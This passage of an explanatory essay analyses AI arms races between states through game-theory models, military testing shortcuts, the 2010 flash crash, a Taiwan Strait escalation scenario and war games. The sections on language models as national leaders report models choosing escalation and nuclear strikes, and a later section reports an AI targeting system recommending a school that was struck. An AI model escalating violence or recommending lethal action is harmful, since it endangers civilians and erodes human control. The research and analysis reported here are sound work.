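| Military and civilian versions | Easy to tell apart | Easy from about 1970 | Hard to tell apart |
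| Limits agreed | None before 1914, treaties in 1922 and 1930 | Treaties from 1972, the last expired in 2026 | No treaty |

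## Why would rivals keep racing if all of them could lose?

Two states may fail to agree on limits even if both want them, because military and civilian AI are so hard to tell apart. But why would each build so much in the meantime, knowing that the other will respond? The oldest mathematical explanation is that governments react to each other without much thought. In later explanations, governments calculate carefully but can still end up with an outcome that is bad for all of them.

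### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson was a British physicist and a Quaker. While serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War, he began to describe the causes of war in equations, and Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, reviews what later researchers made of them. The model follows the arms of two countries, x and y, over time:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

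dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left side of each equation is how fast a country's arms are growing. The numbers k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. The numbers a and b measure how much cost slows each country's buildup, an effect that increases as its own stock grows. Grievance, g or h, covers reasons for arming that would remain even if the rival had no weapons.

Arms stop growing when the right side of both equations is zero. If ab is greater than kl, the drag outweighs the reactions, and the two countries move towards that point wherever they start. If kl is greater than ab, each reaction provokes a larger one, and the race continues without limit.

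Suppose the two countries are identical, with a = g = 1. Their arms settle at 1/(1 − k), where k is the reaction strength. A reaction strength of 0.5 gives a final level of 2, while 0.9 gives 10 and 0.99 gives 100. At 1 or above, their arms never settle. So a small change in how nervous the two governments are affects the final level much more in a tense rivalry than in a calm one.

The rivals would also struggle to tell in time which kind of race they were in. If both countries start with no arms and time is measured in years, a reaction strength of 0.99 gives each of them 9.5 units of arms after ten years, and 1.01 gives them 10.5. Only the first race will ever level off, but after a decade the two differ by less than the usual error in estimates of a rival's forces.

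Adding a third rival can also make arms grow without limit. Two countries that react to each other with a strength of 0.6 settle at an arms level of 2.5. If a third country joins and each reacts to both of the others with the same strength, the combined strength is 1.2 and their arms keep growing. Smith notes that three countries can be unstable together even though every pair would be stable.

The model leaves out budget limits, so a runaway race continues even when a real country would have run out of money. It also leaves out war, which Richardson thought runaway growth could lead to, though in principle it could lead to bankruptcy instead. The variable x can stand for spending, warships or the accuracy of missiles, which makes the model easy to apply and hard to refute. For military AI, nobody knows which quantity x should stand for.

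Richardson found support for his equations in the military spending of Europe's two alliances, which grew exponentially from 1908 to 1914. But spending can also grow this way because of domestic arms industries, or because both countries are reacting to a third. Smith reports that most surveys of the research find limited evidence for stable equations of this kind. Spending by India and Pakistan fitted them fairly well from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down around the time both became nuclear powers.

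Richardson described his equations as "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Governments do sometimes stop to think, and game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, assumes that they do.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had raced. In a stag hunt, named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, hunters can catch a stag if they all keep to their posts, but any of them can leave and catch a hare alone. Each would rather share the stag, but a hunter who suspects that the others will leave goes after the hare.

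The table gives one side's payoffs in each game, with higher numbers better. The other side faces the same choices.

| | Prisoner's dilemma: rival holds back | Prisoner's dilemma: rival races | Stag hunt: rival holds back | Stag hunt: rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The prisoner's dilemma numbers come from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, who use them to describe how supporters of a race see it. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these payoffs for racing are too high. They lower the value of both sides racing from 2 to 1 because of the danger of catastrophe, and the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because a lead may be too small or too brief to let the leader dominate anyone,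 especially if rivals can steal the model.

Their changes do not quite produce a stag hunt. Racing alone has a payoff of 3, the same as when both sides hold back, and racing is still the better choice if the rival races, so a cautious government would still race. The game would be a stag hunt only if racing alone were worth less than 3, as it would be if a government thought its own rushed technology was dangerous even when no rival was racing.

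In the stag hunt, each government's best choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to hold back. With the payoffs in the table, holding back is the better bet only if that chance is above one half. If racing alone is worth 2.5 instead of 2, the chance has to be above two thirds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intended their numbers only as rankings, so these thresholds are illustrations, but they show that two governments may need a lot of trust in each other even when both would prefer to stop.

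This difference should decide what diplomats do. In a prisoner's dilemma, a government that knows its rival has stopped still does better by racing alone, which earns it a payoff of 4. Only changing the payoffs will help, for example through penalties for cheating or inspections quick enough to catch a cheat before it gains an advantage. In a stag hunt, proof that the rival has stopped is enough to make a government stop too. Openness and visible restraint can then end a race without any penalties, and speeches about winning do harm because they make the other side less confident that its rival will stop. Officials who mistake a stag hunt for a prisoner's dilemma may start a race that nobody wanted, while those who make the opposite mistake may hold back and let a rival take the lead.

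Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that there was no race to AGI yet, since governments were investing little in the most advanced models and researchers still moved between countries. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still judged that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans). These judgments offer some reassurance about the most advanced models, but much less about drones and other weapons, which the Chinese leadership has openly made a priority.

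In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study how trust and danger affect whether two rival companies stop racing. In their model, the companies' research raises the risk of a disaster that would wipe out the income of both. Stopping removes any further risk, and the companies keep what they already earn. Trust means confidence that the other company is rational, rather than one that will race whatever happens. With moderate trust, the companies may both stop at once or both race to ruin, and in either case neither could do better by changing course alone. With high trust, the chance that two rational companies race forever shrinks towards zero.

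*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a companion model by Fudenberg and Koh, lets the companies choose a speed while safety research advances at a steady rate. The companies always end up racing if disaster is unlikely, safety research is slow and present income is small. They always end up pacing themselves if disaster is likely, safety research is fast and present income is large, and in between they may do either. So a greater danger can make restraint easier, provided that both sides recognise it and have something to lose. States may be harder to restrain than these companies, because a government may fear that a rival's lead threatens its survival and not just its income.

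### When safety costs speed

Governments and companies often decide how much testing to skip, but seldom face a plain choice between racing and stopping. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of the decision about testing for teams competing to create the first very powerful AI.

Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ (mu). It then chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety is s, its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

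Take two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, and suppose their capabilities turn out to be 1.5 and 1.3. The result depends on what they know:

- *Neither team knows any capability, even its own.* Each expects to win half the time. Cutting safety from 1 to 0.99 would raise a team's chance of winning by half a percentage point. It would also add a one-point risk of disaster in the half of cases that the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss cancel out, so both teams choose complete safety and there is no disaster.
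- *Each team knows only its own capability.* The best choice is to set safety at half of capability, which gives 0.75 and 0.65. The stronger team wins, and the chance of disaster is 25%.
- *Both teams know both capabilities.* The weaker team would lose a careful race and has nothing to gain from the other's success, so it drops every precaution and scores 1.3. The stronger team can afford only 0.2 of safety if it wants to stay in front. It wins by a hair, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

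Knowledge does not always have this effect. If the capabilities had been 1.9 and 0.5, the stronger team would have known it could take every precaution and still win. Had it known only its own capability, it would have run a 5% risk. But at these settings, knowledge adds more risk in close races than it removes in lopsided ones. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give the following average chances of disaster over all possible capabilities, with μ = 2.

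| | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Halving the enmity cuts the danger by almost half, while adding three teams raises it far more than any amount of knowledge does. The percentages depend heavily on μ. When μ is 2, a team that drops every precaution gains as much as it would by moving halfway up the range of ability. If μ were 10, skill would matter much more than risk-taking, and two teams with full knowledge would face a 10% chance of disaster instead of 42%. Nobody has measured μ for AI, so the model can show what would make a real race more or less dangerous, but not how dangerous it would be.

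### Does it help to know how far ahead the rival is?

The finding about knowledge is awkward for arms control, which usually depends on each side learning more about the other. It also assumes that the side with the higher score always wins. In the model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), luck plays a part, and a higher score only improves the odds. The size of the improvement depends on m, the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6 and 98% if m is 20.

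In their main example, knowing each other's capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy only when m is above about 6. Below that, openness is safer, because cutting corners raises a state's chance of winning so little that two well-informed rivals mostly keep their precautions.

Decisiveness, the degree to which effort rather than luck determines the winner, can change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from a pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, the work had become secret, and the American government was about to spend huge sums. Emery-Xu and colleagues read this as a shift from a race that luck might decide to one that effort would decide. If the same holds for AI, the pressure to cut corners should grow as developers become surer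 of what works.

They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. When the loser can cause one too, both sides take fewer precautions, because each gets less of the benefit of its own care. This version is closer to military AI, since both sides will field their weapons and either could have an accident.

Their historical cases are less convincing than their mathematics. They argue that secrecy worsened the missile race, because the United States wrongly believed it was far behind, and that openness worsened the space race, because Sputnik showed everyone that the rivals were close. But Sputnik and the Soviet missile tests alarmed the United States together, so these cases don't separate the effects of secrecy and openness. South Africa, which built six nuclear weapons in secret by 1990, is a better example, because no rival raced to match weapons it did not know about.

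*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines which side is likely to gamble. In its model, states learn more about a technology over time, and each decides whether to use it now or wait until it is safer. A state that is far behind gives up, and a state that is level has a fair chance without taking risks. The danger comes from a hostile state that is slightly behind, because it can win only by using the technology before it is safe. If that state catches up, the danger falls. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, the closest race is always the most dangerous when capabilities are public.

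Stafford and colleagues also found that safety research can backfire. If a risky version of a weapon becomes somewhat safer, a state that would have avoided it may decide to use it, and the total danger may rise. Past a certain point, further safety improvements reduce the total danger, and that point comes sooner between bitter enemies.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants raced an opponent and could choose safe or unsafe development. As this account of laggards would suggest, those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and their general appetite for risk alone did not explain the results. Participants in a game don't answer to ministries, voters or generals, so this is weak evidence about governments, but it supports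 the idea that a state's position in a race affects how careful it is.

Fudenberg and Koh reach a different conclusion about secrecy from Armstrong and colleagues. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, companies find it harder to pace themselves if each can hide its latest model for a while before releasing it. The conclusions differ because Armstrong's teams choose once, so they can use knowledge of their rivals only to judge whether a gamble is worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh's companies choose repeatedly, so each can also use that knowledge to respond when another speeds up, and the prospect of that response discourages cheating. Real rivals choose repeatedly, which favours openness. Openness would help most if states revealed how they test their systems as well as how capable the systems are, since learning that a rival tests carefully gives nobody a reason to hurry.

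### Do armed forces cut corners?

The V-22 Osprey takes off like a helicopter, then tilts its rotors forward to fly like an aeroplane. A rotor that descends too fast at low forward speed can sink into its own turbulence and lose lift, a condition called vortex ring state. The V-22 has a rotor at each wingtip, so if only one loses lift, the aircraft can roll out of control.

In April 2000 a V-22 aircraft descended too fast near Marana, Arizona, and crashed, killing all 19 Marines aboard. According to the GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2001), a letter from the US Congress's auditors, the V-22 programme first planned 103 test conditions for the aircraft's handling, including tests of this hazard. Managers cut the number to 49 to save money and time, and crews flew only 33. The 16 they skipped were at low speeds with heavy loads.

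Paul Lewis reported for FlightGlobal that investigators blamed pilot error and a descent rate far above the flight manual's limit. Skipping tests may therefore not have caused the crash, although the tests could have taught pilots and engineers more about how severe the danger was. The programme manager admitted that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than doing all possible testing. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre quotes the manager and treats testing shortcuts as a factor in at least one of the four crashes during the aircraft's development.

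No rival was racing the United States to build a V-22, so the case shows that armed forces can be careless without an arms race, not that arms races make them careless. The GAO explained that managers across the Pentagon have a reason to put off difficult tests, because a failed test makes a programme look bad and may cost it money. Competition with China would add to this existing pressure. The V-22's problems continued after it entered service. Defense One (2025) reported that the GAO was still asking the Pentagon for a better way to respond to all the aircraft's known safety risks.

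Rivalry is now an official reason to move fast on AI. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend. Hegseth lists testing and certification among the "blockers" the department must remove, and tells officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war. A new board can waive any requirement not set by law. The department also wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release.

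The memorandum requires monthly reports on how fast the main projects field AI, how much people use it, and what difference it makes to missions. It does not require a count of malfunctions. Officers who want to do well on these measures will hurry, whatever they privately think about testing. Hegseth repeated the call for speed in a speech, calling obstacles in testing and contracting "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

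Some of this is defensible. One of the projects gives chatbots to three million military and civilian staff, and an outdated model that drafts memos badly is no safer than a new one. The Pentagon has also long bought software so slowly that it is obsolete when it arrives. But the same memorandum covers AI agents for battle management, including the steps from finding a target to striking it. Thirty days is little time to test a new model for that work, and the next model may arrive before the tests are finished. The memorandum is evidence of what the Pentagon's leaders want, but not of how many tests commanders have skipped since.

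Commanders also have strong reasons to want reliable weapons. A drone that attacks the wrong vehicle wastes a warhead and may kill friendly troops, and soldiers won't use equipment they distrust. Scharre points out that armed forces often accept worse performance in exchange for equipment that survives heat, dust and rough handling. US Navy submarines have a very low accident rate because of strict safety procedures, so a military organisation can be careful for decades when its leaders insist on it.

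Armed forces' interest in reliability has limits, since they routinely accept accidents as part of their work. Scharre notes that accidents caused nearly a third of deaths among US service members from 2006 to 2020. Slow bureaucracy does not protect against rushed work, because a programme can move slowly overall and still rush a critical stage. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to reach its first operational unit, yet production began before the first test flight.

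Armed forces are likely to test whether AI weapons hit their targets much more carefully than they test how those weapons might affect a crisis. If a targeting system misses, the army that bought it suffers most of the harm, so it has a strong reason to test for that failure. If a system starts a fight that neither government wanted, the rival and neighbouring countries suffer too, so a commander has less reason to fund tests against that danger. The models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu describe this kind of shared disaster.

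### When racing is the sensible choice

A state that refuses to race may lose to one that races. In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, the political scientist Glaser (2004) argued that races are not always a mistake, and that a state should build up its arms if this is the best way to protect its interests. Arming may then still provoke a war, but the state's other choices are worse. Otherwise, the build-up makes the state less safe and war needlessly likely.

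Whether rivals keep racing depends partly on power, since a much richer state can expect to win a race and may gain from one. In a 2012 article for his university's magazine, GW Research, Glaser called it a grave mistake to consider only power, because the ease of defence matters too. Distance, especially across water, makes defence easier. So do nuclear weapons, which let a state deter even a much stronger enemy by threatening to retaliate.

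The battleship race fits this reasoning well. Britain was an island that imported much of its food and could not survive losing control of the sea, so it had good reason to outbuild Germany. It was not sensible for Germany to build the same ships, because it was a land power that had neighbors with strong armies on both sides, and a large fleet did little to protect it.

By the same reasoning, the United States has little need to race to defend its own territory, since it has an ocean on either side and a large nuclear arsenal, provided AI does not make that arsenal vulnerable. Taiwan is harder to defend because it lies about 130 kilometres from the Chinese coast at the nearest point, and American forces would have to cross the Pacific to help. Large numbers of cheap autonomous drones might greatly increase an invader's losses, which is why the Pentagon wanted Replicator. So there may be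 a good case for American spending on some kinds of military AI, but not for a general race.

Supporters of a race to AGI make a broader argument, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute. AGI may arrive soon, it may let its owner dominate everyone else, and a hostile state may be trying to build it. If so, holding back could mean permanent submission. Some supporters add that researchers need advanced models to learn how to make them safe, so slowing down would delay safety too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing makes the catastrophe more likely and gives the rival a reason to race. But they take no position on what a state should do if it were certain that its rival would race regardless. Much of their disagreement with the supporters is therefore about whether anyone can be that certain.

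In *Fear Factor* (2024), Glaser describes the same problem in terms of motives, distinguishing a greedy state, which wants to expand, from an insecure one, which arms because it is afraid. The usual advice is to deter a greedy state with greater strength, but the same strength may frighten an insecure state into arming further, a problem known as the security dilemma. In the two games described above, a greedy state would race even if it knew that everyone else had stopped, while an insecure one would be relieved to stop too.

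A government can be greedy about one thing and afraid about another, and other governments may not be able to tell from its weapons which motive is behind them. If China feared American aircraft carriers, it would want long-range drones to find and attack them. It would want many of the same drones to keep those carriers away if it were planning to invade Taiwan.

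## Could weapons acting at machine speed start a war nobody chose?

If American and Chinese drones patrolled the same waters, they could begin fighting before either government gave an order. Writers on military AI use the term "flash war" for fighting that starts or grows because automated systems react to each other faster than humans can intervene. The name comes from the flash crash of 2010, when American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. Scharre made the comparison in an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours. No flash war has happened, so the evidence comes from markets, war games and mistakes in ordinary wars.

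### How commanders could lose control of the pace

A ship's radar cannot detect a missile skimming the waves until it comes over the horizon, roughly 28 kilometres away. At three times the speed of sound, the missile covers that distance in under thirty seconds. In that time the crew has to notice it, decide that it is hostile and fire. Warships have therefore had automatic modes for decades, in which a computer detects and shoots at incoming missiles and an officer can only halt the computer.

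The same pressure applies to attack. If one side's drones strike within seconds of finding a target, and the other side's wait two minutes for a person to approve, the slower side will lose more drones. It has good reason to shorten or drop the approval step, and its rival then has good reason to speed up again. According to the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors' machines made bad decisions but made them faster. Jamming adds to the pressure, as it has in Ukraine.

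Rules can still require human approval after it has stopped working as a check. Suppose an officer supervises forty drones, and each asks for permission to attack once every ten minutes. The officer has fifteen seconds per request, and the image, label and confidence score on the screen all come from the software the officer is supposed to be checking. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three aviators, after the system had classified the aircraft as missiles. *Algorithmic Stability*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, includes this kind of reliance on brittle and opaque recommendations among the ways AI could destabilise a crisis.

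In the last step of the argument, two such forces meet. Each navy can test its drones against one another and against a guess at the enemy's, but rivals keep their targeting software secret, so nobody can test the two together. Rules that are sensible separately can produce absurd results in combination. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used software to price the same biology textbook. One program set its price at 0.998 times the other's, and the second set its price at 1.27 times the first's. Each round raised the prices by about 27%, and the book reached $23.7 million before anyone stepped in. In Richardson's runaway arms race, each reaction also provoked a larger one, but the process took years.

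### The flash crash and the five-second pause

Share prices were already falling on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. According to the two US regulators who reconstructed the crash, a fund manager then began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The manager's program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and resold them within moments, often to each other. Their trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one fourteen-second stretch, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

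At 2:45 pm the futures exchange's safety mechanism stopped trading for five seconds. Prices steadied and began to recover, but by then the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9%. Some shares had traded for a cent and others for $100,000, and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

Every program had done roughly what its owner wanted. But one trader, Navinder Sarao, had tried to mislead the others by placing large orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016, though experts still dispute how much he contributed to the crash. An enemy, or a third country that wanted two rivals to fight, could similarly feed false signals to automated forces.

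The pause worked because every order for those futures went through one exchange, which could stop all the traders at once, so nobody could gain by continuing to trade. Regulators later introduced similar "circuit breakers" for individual shares, and the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law recommends that armed forces learn from them. Scharre, in Foreign Policy (2018), observed that battlefields have no such device. No exchange or regulator can halt two opposing navies at once. A navy that halts its drones may lose them to an enemy that doesn't, and the sinking of a ship can't be cancelled afterwards as a trade can.

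A state could still build a partial circuit breaker on its own. Its drones could stop attacking after a set number of shots and wait for a person to restart them. But an enemy who learned the number could trigger the pause deliberately. A joint pause would need a channel that both sides answer. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and agreed on rules for encounters between their ships in 1972. The United States and China have talked about similar rules, but when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

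### Fifteen minutes in the Taiwan Strait

American plans for defending Taiwan already involve large numbers of uncrewed weapons. The Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* (2026) quotes Admiral Samuel Paparo, who heads US forces in the region, as wanting to turn the Taiwan Strait into "an unmanned hellscape" that would delay an invasion for a month.

Imagine that China is rehearsing a blockade and both navies have dozens of armed uncrewed boats nearby. Each navy has approved two rules. A boat may shoot down anything that approaches it fast on a collision course, and nearby craft may fire on whatever has destroyed one of their own.

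| Time | What happens | Could a human stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| The week before | Officers on each side approve the rules | Easily, by requiring a person's permission for return fire |
| 0 seconds | A Chinese drone swerves around a fishing boat and heads for an American uncrewed boat | Its operator could turn it away, if the link works |
| 6 seconds | The American boat shoots it down | Only someone already watching that boat |
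| 10 seconds | Two Chinese boats fire missiles at the American boat | Hardly anyone, since no report has reached a command post |
| 40 seconds | The American boat sinks, and others launch attack drones at the two Chinese boats and at a crewed frigate that was sending them radar data | An officer could recall the drones during their four-minute flight, unless jamming has cut the link |
| 5 minutes | One drone hits the frigate and kills nine sailors | The captain can defend the ship but cannot call off the attack |
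| 15 minutes | Admirals read the first reports, and each side's data shows the other attacking first | Yes, both could order their forces to hold fire |
| Hours later | The two governments decide whether to retaliate | Yes, but now they have nine deaths to answer for |

The swerve is an accident, but everything the machines do afterwards follows rules that officers approved and thought were defensive. Without automatic return fire, the incident would have ended with the loss of one drone.

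The sequence also leaves people more time to react than a stock market does. An order to sell shares arrives in a fraction of a second, while a missile slower than sound needs more than five minutes to fly 100 kilometres. Commanders therefore have time to respond if their forces stay far apart. Cyberattacks don't allow that time, and an analysis by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese institute, concludes that defenders against them will have to let programs respond without waiting for people.

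Machines could start this fight, but people would have to escalate it into a war. They might do so because the losses in the first five minutes were too great to ignore, or because they trusted a misleading account of what had happened. Three American officers, Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), imagined the second possibility in a fictional history. In it, American and Chinese leaders authorise a limited nuclear exchange without quite knowing why, although neither side has fielded fully autonomous weapons.

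### RAND's game at sea

The American research institute RAND ran a war game of this kind of crisis for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). China was the strongest power in East Asia, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance it. All four had autonomous forces. The Sasakawa analysis describes the players' moves.

In one wargame, the United States and Japan held a naval exercise near disputed islands and set their ships' missile defences to full autonomy. China watched but did nothing at first. Then, on the advice of its AI, it sent one destroyer to blockade a Japanese port. The American players did not see the purpose of this, and the blockade failed. China next used submarines and drones to keep civilian ships in port, and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States began hunting the submarines, China shot down some of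 their uncrewed aircraft. The two allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. China then fired missiles at the whole fleet, which withdrew with damage and casualties. The American players said afterwards that they would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers next.

RAND concluded that the speed of the autonomous systems had led to unintended escalation. Yuna Wong, the lead author, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the machines had escalated in ways people did not expect and could not manage. But in the moves the Sasakawa analysis lists, confusion seems to have done at least as much harm as speed. The Americans misread a blockade that an AI had designed, and the Chinese seem to have assumed that destroying empty ships and aircraft was safe. The human players also made the decision that led to deaths.

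RAND concluded from the game that escalation was less likely when people made the decisions and machines did the fighting, as on the American and Japanese side. It was most likely when machines made the decisions and people were in the line of fire, as on the Chinese side. But the safer arrangement left the United States and Japan reacting while China chose when to escalate. These findings come from a single game, which can show how a crisis might go wrong but not how often it would.

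### Language models as national leaders

Most of the newer experiments replace the human players with language models. These games test the kind of advice an officer might get from such a model during a flash war. They do not test a flash war itself, because the models take turns with no time limit.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) drew attention to the problem with an experiment. In each run, a single language model played all eight invented nations for fourteen simulated days, choosing from 27 actions. The researchers scored each action from −2 for a peaceful step to 60 for a nuclear one. Even with no conflict at the start, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. About 0.2% of its actions were nuclear. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, but a version of GPT-4 without the usual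 training to follow instructions and avoid harm used them in 7% of its actions. The researchers ran each setting only ten times.

Those results had no human players for comparison. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, for a simulated crisis near Taiwan. The teams advised the US president on how to protect an aircraft carrier group from a crowd of small Chinese vessels, and on how far to trust a new AI weapon. In the second round the weapon misfired and killed Chinese crew members. Three models then simulated teams facing the same choices. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 chose 10 and GPT-4o chose 9. The models were more aggressive than the experts in some ways and more cautious in others, such as being more inclined to hold fire unless fired upon. They also made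 a team of pacifists behave almost the same as a team of "aggressive sociopaths", although real people differ a great deal.

In this study, some teams of human experts learned that the AI weapon was very accurate and others that it was not. The teams also differed in how well their crews were trained. Neither difference had a statistically significant effect on what the experts recommended. If commanders set the rules for a weapon without much regard to how well it works, keeping them in charge will help less than it should.

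In the 21 war games of *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), at least one side used nuclear weapons on the battlefield 95% of the time. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers modelled loosely on the Cold War rivals. On each of the 329 turns, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding something, and after a nuclear move the opponent backed down only a quarter of the time. GPT-5.2 used battlefield nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

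Payne's war game also included accidents. A nuclear-level move had a 5 to 15% chance of becoming more violent than intended, and only the side that made it knew the escalation was an accident. Players reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated its less extreme moves.

The rules of the game may explain much of the violence. The side that took the more extreme action usually gained territory, and enough territory won the game. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) describe a game they designed, in which the players set their own aims and wrote their moves freely. Two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute found ways out of the crisis, even after one received new battlefield nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after League and Dawson told one side to settle the dispute on its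 own terms. League and Dawson acknowledge that, with only a few runs of each version, they cannot tell whether the goals or the free choice of moves made the difference. Their explanation is only partly reassuring, because a real government in a crisis usually wants something.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the largest test so far, put crisis and arms-control questions to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis questions, the models recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but threatening to use them 8 to 22% of the time. When the researchers asked the same crisis question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models recommended nuclear threats or use at an average rate of 31%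 when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States.

The gap between 2% and 95% is smaller than it looks, because Payne counted whole games and Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns, so the two players made about 32 decisions per game. In the benchmark, the model with the highest rate chose a nuclear strike in 1.9% of its answers. If each decision in Payne's games independently had that chance of being a nuclear strike, 46% of games would include at least one. The rest of the gap probably reflects the rewards, the deadlines and the way each side reacted to the other.

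These experiments can show what a model tends to recommend and how easily a deadline or a change of wording alters its advice. An officer who asked for options twice and got a nuclear threat only once would learn not to rely on either answer. But the experiments can't show how likely a real crisis is to end in nuclear war, because a real command system includes advisers who argue, subordinates who may question an order, and leaders whose own families would be among the dead. The software in a drone boat is also very different from a chatbot playing a president, and nobody outside the armed forces has published comparable tests of how two rivals' weapons would interact.

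### Maven and the school in Minab

Actual war has tested one part of the argument, the human check on software's recommendations. American forces used Maven to help find targets in the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. If such a system proposed 1,000 targets in a day and twenty teams shared the checking equally, each team would have less than half an hour per target.

On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. It also cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Officials involved in an internal Pentagon review told Bloomberg that outdated intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI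 had all contributed, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a newsletter openly hostile to the Trump administration.

AI's role in the strike is still disputed. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a human had made the final decision. The Pentagon began an investigation in March that could settle some of this, but by July it had delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In late October, EconoTimes described the investigation as still unpublished.

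Petraeus and Bloomberg's sources could both be right, since a person may have approved a target that Maven suggested on the basis of old data. How long that person had and what else they could consult matter more. Minab was far from a flash war, because the school could not move, Tomahawks are slower than an airliner, and Iran did nothing that forced the Americans to hurry. If the reports are correct, the human check failed even though there was time for it to work, which is a bad sign for faster conflicts.

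### What might slow things down

Commanders have their own reasons to keep control of autonomous weapons. A boat that opens fire early can ruin a plan or reveal where the fleet is, and an officer whose drones start a war would hurt their chances of promotion. But commanders may also give up control on purpose. In RAND's wargame, players changed how autonomous their systems were to show resolve, much as a driver in a game of chicken might throw away the steering wheel. The tactic works only if the other side notices and understands it.

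Politicians usually slow a crisis down. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane, and the Chinese pilot died. The two governments spent eleven days negotiating the release of the American crew, and no fighting followed. Politicians are likely to be even more patient when no one has died. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone that had cost more than $100 million. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last moment, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft.

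This is probably the best argument against the flash-war scenario, but if countries find it easier to accept the loss of uncrewed craft, their rivals will also find it easier to attack them. If incidents became ten times as common and each was half as likely to lead to war, the overall danger would be five times as great. Wong's team had wondered before the game whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring. In the game, this was the case until the first people died, and then, she said, tensions rose.

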